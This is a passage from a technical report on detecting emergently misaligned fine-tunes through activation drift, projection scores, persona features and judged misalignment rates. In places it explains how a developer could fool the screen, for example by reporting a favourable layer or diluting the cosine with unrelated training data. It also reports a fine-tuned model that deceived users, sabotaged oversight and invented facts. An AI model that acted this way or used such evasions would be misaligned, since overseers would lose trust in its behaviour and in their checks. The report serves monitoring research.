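where $\bar p_\ell$ is the average projection of a group's drifts onto the direction and $\sigma_\ell^{\,\text{benign}}$ is the standard deviation of the benign controls' projections. The layer with the largest $d_\ell$ is the natural choice, and if several neighboring layers are nearly tied, the middle one is probably the safest.

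### Fixing the layer in advance

The tester should choose the layer using known organisms and controls, and fix it before scoring any derivative. If a harmless derivative had a 5% chance of a high score at each of 36 independent layers, the chance of at least one high score would be $1 - 0.95^{36}$, or 84%. The true figure is lower because real layers are far from independent, since each one passes on most of what it receives. Even so, a tester who reports the highest score from any layer will raise many false alarms. A developer who wants a clean result could instead report the lowest.

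Scores from different layers are also on different scales. The residual stream vector usually gets longer as layers add to it, so a cut-off calibrated at layer 23 does not apply at layer 27.

The direction must come from the same layer as the drift. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared directions for personas, the characters a model can adopt, across layers. The directions changed gradually in the early layers, then turned sharply at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. A direction extracted just before the turn is a poor match for drift measured just after it. Nghiem and colleagues use layer 14 in the same Llama model, so an off-by-one error could matter there. This error is easy to make because some software counts the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, as layer 0.

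### From activations to a score

Once the direction, prompts, token position and layer are fixed, the tester averages each model's activations over the prompts. Subtracting the base model's average $\bar h_B$ from the derivative's gives the drift $\Delta$. The tester then takes the dot product of the drift with the unit direction $v$, $p = \Delta \cdot v$, and divides it by a scale $c$ to get the score, $s = p/c$.

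Projecting each prompt's difference and then averaging gives the same $p$ as averaging first, and also lets the tester see whether the whole prompt set moved or only a few prompts did. However, the average of the prompts' cosines generally differs from the cosine of the average drift.

The simplest scale is the length of the base model's average activation, $c = \lVert \bar h_B \rVert$. Nghiem and colleagues divide by it because it varies about 80-fold across their models, so a drift of ten units could be large in one model and trivial in another. If a tester screens only derivatives of a single base model, this scale is constant, so dividing by it changes the units of the scores but not their order.

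Dividing the projection by the drift's length, $c = \lVert \Delta \rVert$, gives the cosine between the drift and the direction. This can change how the models rank, because their drifts differ in length. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in several ways, measured each model's drift on a fixed set of inputs, and projected it onto a direction computed from misaligned minus aligned answers. The projections were similar in size, +15.1 after rank-1 LoRA and −16.1 after full fine-tuning, but the drifts were 88 and 154 units long, so the cosines were +0.17 and −0.10. Relative to drift length, the LoRA model moved further toward the direction than the fully fine-tuned model moved away from it.

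The cosine also discards the size of the drift, which a screener may need. In LLaMA and Gemma, the two models where Nghiem and colleagues saw harmless and misaligned fine-tunes drift the same way, nearly every cosine with the main axis of drift in the seven-trait space was about 0.98, so only the size of the drift distinguished them. But under full fine-tuning, drift along this axis leveled off within 10 training steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and after that its size was a poor measure of how far misalignment had progressed.

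The third option is to compare the projection with those of benign controls:

$$z = \frac{p - \mu_0}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' projections. Subtracting $\mu_0$ matters because harmless training may also move models along the direction. For a fixed set of controls this keeps the derivatives in the same order, but it also tells the screener how unusual a projection is among harmless fine-tunes.

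Drake and Eberstadt provide numbers for such a comparison. They repeated LoRA training with five random seeds on insecure code and on secure code, starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen model. The projections were 7.9 ± 1.2 for insecure code and 0.4 ± 1.2 for secure code. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the average insecure-code model is about 6 standard deviations above the secure-code controls. For Qwen without instruction tuning, the projections were 8.6 ± 1.4 and 0.2 ± 0.8, a gap of more than 10 standard deviations on the same assumption.

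These gaps are imprecise because five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The usual 95% interval extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the gap of 6 with the instruction-tuned model could be anywhere from about 2 to 10. The five controls also share one dataset, so they only show how much the projection varies between seeds. Harmless derivatives trained on other subjects could vary much more.

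The controls also need to match the derivative's training method. The secure-code models trained with LoRA had cosines near zero, but those trained with full fine-tuning averaged −0.065. If the controls were LoRA models, a harmless derivative made by full fine-tuning would look unusually safe, and a misaligned one could look ordinary.

### A worked comparison

In this invented example, activations have three dimensions. The base model's average activation is $(10, 2, 0)$, with length $\sqrt{104} \approx 10.2$, and the misalignment direction is $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Derivative A drifts by $(0.5, 0, 1.2)$ and derivative B by $(5, 0, 1.2)$. The direction has no component along the first axis, so both projections are $0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1.2 = 0.96$. Suppose benign controls have an average projection of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

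| Measure | Derivative A | Derivative B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the drift | 1.30 | 5.14 |
| Projection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Projection divided by base length | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Standard deviations above benign controls | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Cosine of the drift with the direction | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Change in the activation's own cosine | 0.083 | 0.025 |

The projection shows that the two fine-tuned models have moved equally far toward known misaligned models. Dividing by the base length shows that this movement is about 9% of a typical activation. Comparison with benign controls shows that both movements are unusual for harmless training, which is the best reason to examine both models.

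The cosines show how much else changed. Most of A's drift lies along the misalignment direction, so movement toward misalignment is the main effect of its fine-tuning. B changed much more, mostly along the first axis, perhaps because it learned a new language or answer format. B's lower cosine doesn't make it safe, because it moved as far along the misalignment direction as A did. A screener who used only the cosine might pass B, and a developer could exploit this by adding a lot of unrelated training data to lower a harmful model's cosine.

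However, a very large drift can have a noticeable component along the direction by chance, and B's low cosine is a reason to consider that explanation. The screener could compare B with benign controls that drifted equally far. If their projections are similar to B's, B's score is probably a side effect of heavy training.

The last row applies the measure from Haseeb and Tahir's layer scan to the two derivatives. A's value is more than three times B's because B's activation has become about 50% longer, so the same movement is a smaller part of it. This difference may be meaningful, since each layer in most current models rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it, and the same movement can therefore have less effect inside a longer activation. But the measure is not the projection score, and the two may peak at different layers.

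The distance from benign controls is the most useful main score for screening. The tester should also report the cosine and the length of the drift, since the main score alone doesn't determine either.

### Numerical traps

A few coordinates of the residual stream can be far larger than all the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four such values among the about 40,000 activations in each layer of LLaMA2-7B, often several orders of magnitude above the median. According to *House of Cards* (2024), these large values occur in a few fixed coordinates at the first token or at delimiter tokens, appear after several early layers and shrink near the last layer. They are therefore likely to be present in the middle layers, where Nghiem and colleagues read activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that residual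 connections carry most of them from layer to layer in LLaMA and Qwen models, so moving by a layer or two won't avoid them.

New architectures may not remove outlier activations. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the same kind of outlier reappeared inside it. It is unknown whether this also happens in much larger models.

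Suppose an activation has 5,120 coordinates of size about 1, so its length is about 72. If one coordinate grows to 1,000, the length becomes about 1,003, and any score divided by that length shrinks 14-fold. If fine-tuning then changes that coordinate by 1%, the drift gains 10 units along it. A direction with a weight of 0.1 on that coordinate adds 1 unit to the projection, which may have nothing to do with misalignment. Large coordinates can also distort cosines between activations. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity of any two tokens.

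Subtracting the base model's activations removes an outlier from the drift if it is the same in both models, but the outlier remains in the base length. Reading only the last prompt token avoids outliers at the first token, but many chat formats end the prompt with a line break or other delimiter, which can also have outliers, so the tester should still check for them. A simple check is to list the products $v_i\Delta_i$, which add up to the projection, and recompute the score without the largest few. If the score drops sharply, it depends on a few coordinates.

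Whitening is a more thorough correction that rescales activation space so the directions in which activations normally vary a lot no longer dominate. Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment directions from Qwen2.5-32B with and without instruction training. The cosine was about 0.80 in the original space but 0.31 after whitening, so high raw cosines can overstate how much two directions share. Whitening needs far more data than the score does. The activations from 115 prompts vary in at most 114 dimensions, which is too few to estimate normal variation in a space of several thousand.

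Differences in numerical precision can look like drift. Syed trained adapters on 4-bit weights, a common way to save memory. If a tester runs such a derivative in 4-bit form and its base model in 16-bit form, the measured drift includes the effect of rounding the weights. More prompts won't average this away, because the same rounded weights process every prompt. Rounding is also coarser for large coordinates. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so a coordinate in that range can only change in steps of 4.

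The tester should therefore load both models at the same precision, run them with the same software and compute the averages in 32-bit arithmetic. If a developer releases a derivative only in 4-bit form, the tester can round the base model the same way. The tester can measure the effect of a precision mismatch by scoring the base model at one precision against itself at another, since any nonzero projection then comes from rounding.

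The cosine is unstable when the drift is close to zero. In the invented example, a drift of $(0, 0.006, 0.008)$ has a cosine of 1, although its projection is only 0.01, about a thousandth of the base length. A rounding error of 0.02 in the first coordinate lowers the cosine to 0.45 without changing the projection. Nghiem and colleagues saw a milder case in Gemma after fine-tuning on number sequences. The drift was only 1.6% of the base length, and its cosine with the main axis was 0.88, the only clear exception among cosines that were otherwise near 0.98.

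If the drift is exactly zero, as happens when the tester forgets to load the adapter, the cosine is undefined. As a safeguard, the tester can split the prompts in half and compute the drift on each half. If the two drifts point in clearly different directions, the tester should report the projection without the cosine.

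## How closely the score tracks measured misalignment

A projection score is useful for screening only if it is higher in models that behave worse. The cleanest test would be to take one direction from known misaligned fine-tunes, score with it derivatives that other people made from the same base model, and compare the scores with judgments of the models' answers. None of the four closest studies, by Nghiem and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Syed, and Nadaf, does this. The first three compare related scores with behavior in models the researchers trained themselves. Nadaf's study is mainly useful for what it shows about measuring the behavior.

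### A monitor tested on 468 checkpoints

In the largest comparison, published in June 2026 and later revised, Nghiem and colleagues used four instruction-following models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Before fine-tuning, they extracted seven directions from each model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired every prompt with the same 30 questions, which gave 150 activations per set. The trait's direction is the difference between the two sets' averages, scaled to length 1. They measured both the activations and drift at the last input token.

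They then fine-tuned each model on seven datasets with three random seeds, using rank-16 LoRA and 1,000 examples per run, and measured 13 checkpoints during training. Four datasets were for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, grade-school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant complies with a few harmful requests. They held out the other three for testing: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. Other researchers designed the number sequences to cause emergent misalignment, but the sequences did not cause it in these four models.

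At every checkpoint, the model answered each of 72 questions once, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The misalignment rate uses the usual cut-off of 30 and excludes refusals, incoherent text and unrelated code. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its rate exceeds 6%, a threshold the researchers chose using the calibration data. Of the 468 held-out checkpoints, 217 are dangerous and 251 are safe.

A regression, fitted separately for each model on the calibration checkpoints, converts the drift into a predicted misalignment rate. The monitor flags a checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%. The researchers tried several kinds of regression, including ridge regression, which is linear with a penalty on large coefficients, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn thresholds and combinations. They also gave the regressions other measures of drift for comparison:

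| Measure of drift | Regression | False negative rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "evil" persona direction | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Dominant drift axis alone | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Seven components fitted to drift | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Plain drift length | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

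The persona direction is the average difference between the evil and helpful answers that the untouched model wrote under opposing instructions. The dominant drift axis is the direction in the seven-trait space along which the calibration runs varied most, and it accounts for 78.6% of their variation. Fine-tuned models generally moved along it toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The seven components are the main axes of variation in the full activation space. The researchers computed them separately for each model, without using the traits.

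The seven-trait monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 safe ones. The persona direction missed 8 and flagged 64 safe ones, so someone screening with it would spend much of their time examining safe checkpoints.

### One direction against several

The table's rows differ in the type of regression as well as the number of directions, so the large gap between seven directions and one can't be attributed to the number of directions alone. With ridge regression, the seven traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints, flagged 21.1% of safe ones and had an AUROC of 0.936, which is no better than the persona direction. With a random forest, the persona direction missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints, flagged 8.4% of safe ones and had an AUROC of 0.932. The seven traits are clearly better only when a nonlinear regression combines them.

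This has a simple explanation. A linear regression multiplies each of the seven projections by a weight $w_t$ and adds them up, and

$$\sum_t w_t\,(\Delta \cdot d_t) = \Delta \cdot \Bigl(\sum_t w_t d_t\Bigr),$$

where $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$. The right-hand side is a projection onto one direction. Every ridge result is therefore the result of a single projection score with a cut-off, however many directions went in.

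Ridge regression also combines the seven fitted components into one direction, derived from the drift of known fine-tunes and their measured misalignment rates. This is the nearest published equivalent of the screening test. It caught 82% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2% of safe ones. A variant that chose components for their relation to the misalignment rate performed almost the same. It missed 19.8% of dangerous checkpoints, flagged 2.0% of safe ones and had an AUROC of 0.960. An AUROC of about 0.96 is a reasonable estimate for a single direction when the test data resemble the calibration data. However, the researchers tested their own models and fitted the direction by regression instead of averaging differences between misaligned fine-tunes and controls.

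A monitor using one direction can also perform nearly as well as one using seven, if it is the right direction. Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, using only calibration data to decide which to drop, until only honesty remained. A random forest using only the honesty projection missed 2.8% of dangerous held-out checkpoints. They list no false positive rate for it, so it may not be a better screen than the persona direction. A monitor using harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every dangerous LLaMA checkpoint. Replacing power-seeking and helpfulness with honesty and corrigibility matched the full monitor's four misses and five false alarms.

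The choice of directions therefore matters more than their number, but no choice is best for every model. The researchers ranked the traits by how much each contributed in LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen, and the median correlation between the models' rankings was only 0.04. Picking a direction because it worked well in another base model is therefore quite risky.

They also checked whether any seven directions would have been enough. They extracted directions for verbosity, formality, technicality, humor, concreteness, warmth and creativity in a similar way, and drew sets of seven random directions at right angles to one another. With the same random forest, the stylistic directions missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints and the random ones 43.9%, compared with 1.8% for the alignment traits. Having seven inputs therefore doesn't by itself explain the alignment traits' low miss rate. Both alternatives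 did worse than drift length alone, so projecting onto unsuitable directions can discard useful information.

The comparison with the persona direction is less direct because the methods differed. The researchers averaged the persona direction over answer tokens and measured drift along it on 20 prompts, but they extracted the trait directions at the last input token and used 115 prompts. These choices could explain some of the difference in results. The 468 checkpoints also come from only 36 training runs, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The 95% interval for the share of dangerous checkpoints missed is 12% to 39% for drift length, 8% to 32% for the dominant axis and 7% to 31% for the seven components. These intervals overlap too much to rank the three measures. The interval for the seven traits is 0.4% to 3.6%, which is below all three.

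### Why drift length does so well

Drift length doesn't depend on direction, so it cannot distinguish a model that has become harmful from one that has learned French. Its AUROC is still higher than the persona direction's, probably because of which safe checkpoints the test included. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 come from the number-sequence runs, which barely moved the models' activations. The other 95 come from runs that did become dangerous, mostly from before that point. In those runs, drift and the misalignment rate both grow as training proceeds.

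The test set therefore contains almost no models that changed a lot and stayed harmless, so drift length is a good guide to how badly a model behaves. A collection of real derivatives would include many extensively trained harmless models, and drift length would probably do much worse on them. All the AUROCs in the table, including the 0.989 for the seven traits, come from the same easy comparison, although separate runs on matched harmless data suggest that the trait monitor depends on it less.

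Drift length also missed 24% of dangerous checkpoints despite its high AUROC. AUROC depends only on whether dangerous checkpoints rank above safe ones, while the error rates depend on whether the predicted misalignment rate is on the correct side of 6%. A regression that predicts 5% for dangerous checkpoints and 1% for safe ones ranks them perfectly but flags none. More than half of each method's misses come from one model. LLaMA's runs on subtly wrong advice account for 27 of the 52 misses by drift length. For the dominant axis, 35 of 41 misses are in LLaMA, and for the seven fitted components, 33 of 39 are in Qwen. These are largely failures to convert drift into the correct rate for one model, which a better cut-off might fix.

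Rewording the prompts used to derive the directions had a similar effect. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 system prompts, the seven-trait monitor's AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but its miss rate at the same cut-off rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

The conversion also depends heavily on having suitable misaligned examples. When Nghiem and colleagues removed bad medical advice from the calibration data and tested on it instead, the seven-trait monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in LLaMA and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. The Qwen and Gemma results were inevitable because a random forest predicts averages of the rates in its training data. None of the remaining calibration checkpoints for those models exceeded 6%, so no prediction could either. A simple cut-off on a projection score does not have this ceiling, but the tester still needs misaligned examples to choose the cut-off.

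### Two runs with the same score

Two models can move about equally far along the same axis and have very different misalignment rates. In Nghiem and colleagues' LLaMA experiments, one run trained on insecure code and another trained on subtly wrong advice both moved about 0.49 along the dominant drift axis, measured as a share of the original activation's length. The insecure-code run had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, while the advice run had a rate of 29.2%. A formula that uses only this distance would predict the same rate for both, so it would be wrong by at least 12.6 percentage points for at least one of them.

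This probably contributed to the large number of misses in LLaMA. The calibration data included the insecure-code run, so the regression was fitted to a safe model that had moved by 0.49. That would have lowered the predicted rates for the advice runs, which moved equally far.

The two runs did have different profiles across the seven traits, and the random forest uses those differences. Any single direction along which the runs differ could also separate them. The dominant axis is a poor candidate because the researchers chose it to capture as much variation as possible, whatever its cause, and the runs they computed it from included harmless mathematics training. A direction computed as misaligned fine-tunes minus benign controls captures the relevant difference more directly, but it would still fail to separate some other pair of models.

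The judge may have widened the gap in this example. Models trained on insecure code often answer with unrelated code, and the misalignment rate leaves those answers out, so the 4.0% covers only the remaining answers.

Using the cosine instead of the projection wouldn't help. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the LoRA rank from 4 to 128 on three datasets. The direction of drift in the seven-trait space hardly changed, with a cosine of at least 0.89 to the rank-16 drift. But the misalignment rate, pooled over four models, rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. In Qwen it rose from 0% to 23%. The cosine can indicate what kind of change fine-tuning has made, but in these runs it was a poor guide to how strongly that change affected the answers.

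### When the flag appears

In most runs, the monitor did not give advance warning, which it could do if activations changed before answers did. Of the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, it first flagged four before the misalignment rate crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. The longest average lead was ten steps, for LLaMA on risky financial advice. All five false positives came from runs that later crossed 6%, so they were loosely early warnings.

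The timing matters to a developer watching a training run, but someone screening a finished derivative sees only the last checkpoint, where the monitor did even better. Across the 36 finished runs, its predictions ranked every dangerous model above every safe one. However, the runs that stayed safe throughout were all number-sequence runs, so this perfect ranking mostly shows that the monitor can distinguish dangerous models from models that barely changed.

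### Effect size and behavior in four small models

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed fine-tuned four models on the same insecure code, which allows a comparison between them. The effect size is again the drift divided by the spread between prompts, and the behavior is measured as the share of 115 answers that contain code or references to insecure programming.

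| Model | Effect size | Answers with code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 614.4 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.5 | 66% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 24.0 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.6 | 63% |

Gemma has by far the largest effect size but the smallest share of answers with code, while Llama has the smallest effect size and nearly the largest share. The rank correlation across the four models is −0.4. Four models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but they are enough to show that a larger effect size in one model than in another does not mean worse behavior.

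This is to be expected, because the effect size depends on the spread as well as the drift. A drift of 10 units gives an effect size of 18.6 if the spread is 0.54, and 614 if the spread is 0.016. Gemma's very large value could therefore mean that its activations hardly vary between prompts. This is plausible at the last prompt token, because chat formats usually end every prompt with the same few tokens.

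Unscaled projections are no easier to compare, since activation lengths vary so much between models. Dividing by the base model's activation length corrects for that, but the same relative movement can still change the answers more in one model than in another. When Nghiem and colleagues steered their models, LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen remained coherent with a push half as long as the average activation, while Gemma did so only when the push was reduced to a quarter of that average.

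A random forest calibrated on the four original models was also tested on two larger ones with 14 billion parameters, after dividing by activation length. It caught all 49 dangerous checkpoints in Microsoft's Phi-4 but missed all 55 in Qwen 2.5 14B. A cut-off from one base model may therefore fail on another, and a tester needs judged examples from the new model to find out. Ranking derivatives of one base model by score is reasonable as long as the prompts, layer and direction are the same.

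Syed's results cover only one insecure-code model per family, so they cannot show whether the score follows behavior within a family. The code counts also include the answers that Nghiem and colleagues exclude from their misalignment rate. For example, the fine-tuned Llama answered 12 of 15 neutral reasoning questions with code.

### What OpenAI's persona features predicted

Wang and colleagues tested whether the activity of one sparse autoencoder feature, the "toxic persona" feature, could identify misaligned versions of GPT-4o. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on 6,000 examples in each run, using separate correct and incorrect datasets for code and eight subjects of advice. The incorrect advice included both obvious and subtle errors. They measured how much fine-tuning increased the feature's average activity over 44 prompts. Their judge rated answers from 1 to 5 for how evil they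 were and counted ratings of 4 and 5 as misaligned, which is stricter than the original rule for emergent misalignment.

The increase in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For some features, the activity on a single prompt was enough to do this. This is the strongest published result for a single internal measure, and unlike the effect size in Syed's study, it comes from comparing many fine-tunes of the same model.

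This result is also partly circular, because the researchers selected the feature using nine of the misaligned models and the same 44 prompts. The models trained on subtly incorrect advice are a somewhat fairer test because they were not used in the selection, but their subjects overlap with those of the models that were. The 44 prompts, which tend to elicit misaligned answers, separated the models better than unrelated prompts from a general instruction dataset, so a test that uses only ordinary prompts may be less effective.

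The cases where the feature and the judged rate disagree are more informative. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score first became clearly positive at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's early rise could be a sign of a tendency that the 44 prompts fail to bring out, or it could be a response to a small amount of bad data that never makes the finished model behave badly. A tester who defines misalignment by the judged rate would count these models as false positives.

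A model that the researchers trained to cheat on coding problems supports the first reading. It scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in the comparison models, though less active than in the broadly misaligned ones. On other evaluations, it was more inclined to deceive users about its tools, sabotage oversight and invent facts it couldn't know. The feature had indicated a real problem that the main evaluation missed. This is a single case, and the researchers call it suggestive.

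The researchers found the opposite disagreement in some models fine-tuned on human-written answers and code, which had moderate or high misalignment scores but low feature activity. The scores rose with incoherence, and fell below 1% when the researchers kept only checkpoints with few incoherent answers. They think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment. If so, the low feature activity was arguably more accurate than the judge, which had labeled some garbled or flippant answers as malicious.

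The feature's activity also fell when further training reduced misalignment. The researchers trained the insecure-code model on correct examples, and 35 steps lowered its misalignment rate from about 15% to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with good health advice. After the health advice, though, the feature's activity stayed above its original level, so a repaired model could still get a raised score.

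Feature activity is not quite a projection score, because the autoencoder sets most features to zero on each token. A score based on one rising feature also captures only part of what fine-tuning changes. Vetter and colleagues found that misaligned fine-tuning amplifies harmful features and suppresses features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. A projection onto the difference between misaligned and harmless models can include both kinds of change.

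### Errors in the judged rate

The judged misalignment rate, which every comparison so far treats as the truth, has errors of its own, partly because it is based on few answers. When all 72 answers count, a checkpoint needs five misaligned ones to exceed the 6% line. A model with a true rate of 4% on every question would land above the line by chance about one time in six, and one with a true rate of 10% would land below it about one time in seven. A monitor could hardly agree with such labels 98% of the time unless most checkpoints were far from the line, as the number-sequence runs and the late checkpoints of harmful runs were. Its accuracy on borderline models is probably much lower.

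Even if none of 72 independent answers is misaligned, the true misalignment rate could still be as high as about 4%, by the usual 95% upper confidence bound.

The judge is another source of error. Nghiem and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade the final answers from their 36 held-out runs, using the same instructions as GPT-4o. The two judges' alignment scores correlated at 0.92. They agreed less on whether a particular answer was misaligned (kappa 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and less still on whether to exclude an answer (kappa 0.47). Even so, the misalignment rates of whole models correlated at 0.97, and both judges put the same models above 6%. Averaging largely cancels out disagreements about single answers. It would not remove errors that both judges share, and two language models may well have many of the same tendencies.

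In a second behavioral test, the researchers gave each checkpoint 140 new prompts on the seven traits and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers on a three-point scale. The monitor was trained only on the original misalignment rate, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the decline on this new test. When the researchers counted a decline of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 as dangerous, the monitor agreed with the new labels for 96.4% of checkpoints. It missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints in Qwen and hardly any in the other models. The result is encouraging, though the new prompts cover the same seven traits as the directions.

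Nadaf's judge gives coarse scores, which makes the misalignment rate sensitive to small changes at the cut-off. If the judge scores 10 of 100 answers at 20, another 15 at 30, and the rest higher, the misalignment rate is 10% under the rule "below 30" and 25% under the rule "30 or below". A small change in how the judge uses the score 30 could also make a model look much better or worse, even if its answers stay the same.

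Nadaf also found a case where the judged rates did not reproduce the basic result that insecure code causes more misalignment than a version presented as teaching material, which should be harmless. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on each dataset. Over 400 answers per model, the insecure-code models had misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, while the teaching models had rates of 4.5% to 8.0%. The uncertainty is large because the answers came from only eight questions, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. For the insecure-code model with the highest rate, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 15%. A projection score that ranked these models in the expected order would have looked wrong when compared with the judged rates.

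### A margin in place of a judge

For these reasons, Nadaf mainly uses a measure that needs no new answers and no judge at test time. For each question $q_i$ he stores one misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and one aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length. The log-probability margin of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$\mathcal{M}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_\theta(a_i^+ \mid q_i)}{p_\theta(a_i^- \mid q_i)},$$

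where $p_\theta(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model would write exactly answer $a$ to question $q$. Each term equals the bad answer's log-probability minus the good one's. A higher margin means that the model has moved toward the misaligned answers relative to the aligned ones.

In an invented example, the base model assigns log-probabilities of −120 to the bad answer and −80 to the good one, so its margin is −40. After fine-tuning, the values are −95 and −78, so the margin is −17. This is a large increase of 23, but the good answer is still about 24 million times more likely than the bad one, and sampled answers might all look fine. The margin can therefore show a shift that does not appear in the judged rate at all, and for the same reason it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves.

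The margin varies continuously, so it avoids coarse scores around a cut-off. It also has no sampling noise from generated answers, although the choice of questions and stored answers still affects it. It requires about as little computation as the projection test, because the model processes each answer only once.

The margin's main weakness is that, like the projection score, it can also rise after harmless fine-tuning. In Nadaf's comparison of the two code datasets, the margin rose by 39.5 after 375 training steps on insecure code and by 35.0 after the same number on the teaching version, which was the control. Insecure code raised it more, as expected, but the control's increase was almost 90% as large.

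A later experiment in the same paper gives the changes for the misaligned and aligned answers separately. Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in the margin:

| Training data | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 111.8 | 66.0 | 45.8 |
| Bad medical advice | 120.8 | 84.3 | 36.5 |
| Risky financial advice | 120.3 | 73.6 | 46.7 |
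| Extreme sports | 117.7 | 77.1 | 40.7 |
| Harmless mixture of the four subjects | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Every kind of training made both the aligned and the misaligned answers much more likely, perhaps because the stored answers resemble the training answers in length and style. The harmless mixture looks worse than insecure code when judged only by the rise for misaligned answers, and worse than bad medical advice when judged by the change in margin. The values for single subjects come from one training run each, and the aligned column has no error estimates, so small differences in the last column may be noise. But a tester who treated any rise in the margin as a sign of misalignment would also flag the harmless model.

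The margin is therefore better as a second measure of behavior than as a replacement for judged answers. A tester should compare each derivative's margin with those of benign controls, as with the projection, and report the two halves separately. The margin would also be useful to compare with the projection score, since it takes little compute and needs only output probabilities, not activations. If it identified misaligned derivatives equally well, testers would have less reason to extract a direction.

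## Harmless fine-tunes that score high

A harmless fine-tuned model may score high because most narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in a similar way along the misalignment direction. Its training data may also share a topic or style with the data used to train the deliberately misaligned models that supplied the direction, or training may have moved it away from its usual manner as an assistant. These causes can occur together and cannot be distinguished from the score alone.

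### How harmless training moves a model

Training on a narrow dataset rewards the same kind of answer in every example and does not penalize the model for changing its answers to other prompts. Zhang and colleagues think that LoRA training therefore shifts the model in broad directions that depend on the training answers. They hypothesize that the shift spreads to unrelated prompts when the examples are too similar for the model to learn which prompts it should apply to. This hypothesis also covers harmless answers. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA and Gemma models fine-tuned on harmless mathematics drifted in the same direction as those fine-tuned on bad medical advice, but less far.

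A shared topic has a similar effect, as in the invented example where a derivative trained on good medical advice outscored a misaligned one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow training leaves readable traces in activation differences, so a tester should expect the drift to reflect the subject of the training data.

A change in the assistant's manner is a less obvious cause of high scores. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told models to play many different characters and averaged the activations over each character's answers. The axis is the difference between the default assistant's activations and the average for the other characters. The researchers conclude that post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) only loosely ties a model to the assistant persona, so ordinary fine-tuning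 might loosen that tie further. A model fine-tuned to write dialogue for game villains, for example, could move far from the assistant persona without becoming harmful to its users. Anthropic's *assistant axis* article describes models that turn to theatrical, mystical prose when steered far from the assistant, which is strange but not malicious.

Nadaf found that his reckless-versus-cautious subspace overlaps the assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565 over three layers. If a single misalignment direction overlapped the assistant direction that much, a fine-tuned model whose activations moved 10 units directly away from the assistant would get an unscaled score of 5.65, even if nothing else changed.

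But a tester can't dismiss this part of the score, because misaligned models also lose some of the assistant's manner. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* compared misaligned fine-tunes with control fine-tunes and found that the sparse autoencoder feature whose activity fell the most was an "assistant persona" feature. Steering with it brought misalignment scores below 1%.

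### Same prompts, dangerous or harmless answers

The most direct test of these false alarms is a matched experiment by Nghiem and colleagues. They took prompts from the extreme-sports dataset, where every answer is a first-person story that endorses reckless behavior. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a second story that took safety seriously. They trained each of their four models on 1,000 dangerous answers and, separately, on the 1,000 harmless answers to the same prompts. Using three random seeds gave 24 runs, and they measured 13 checkpoints in each. They reused the monitors they had already fitted to other datasets, without adjusting them.

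The table shows results at the end of training. Drift is the length of the drift vector in the seven-trait space. The drift ratios for Mistral and Gemma are estimates based on the midpoints of the published intervals.

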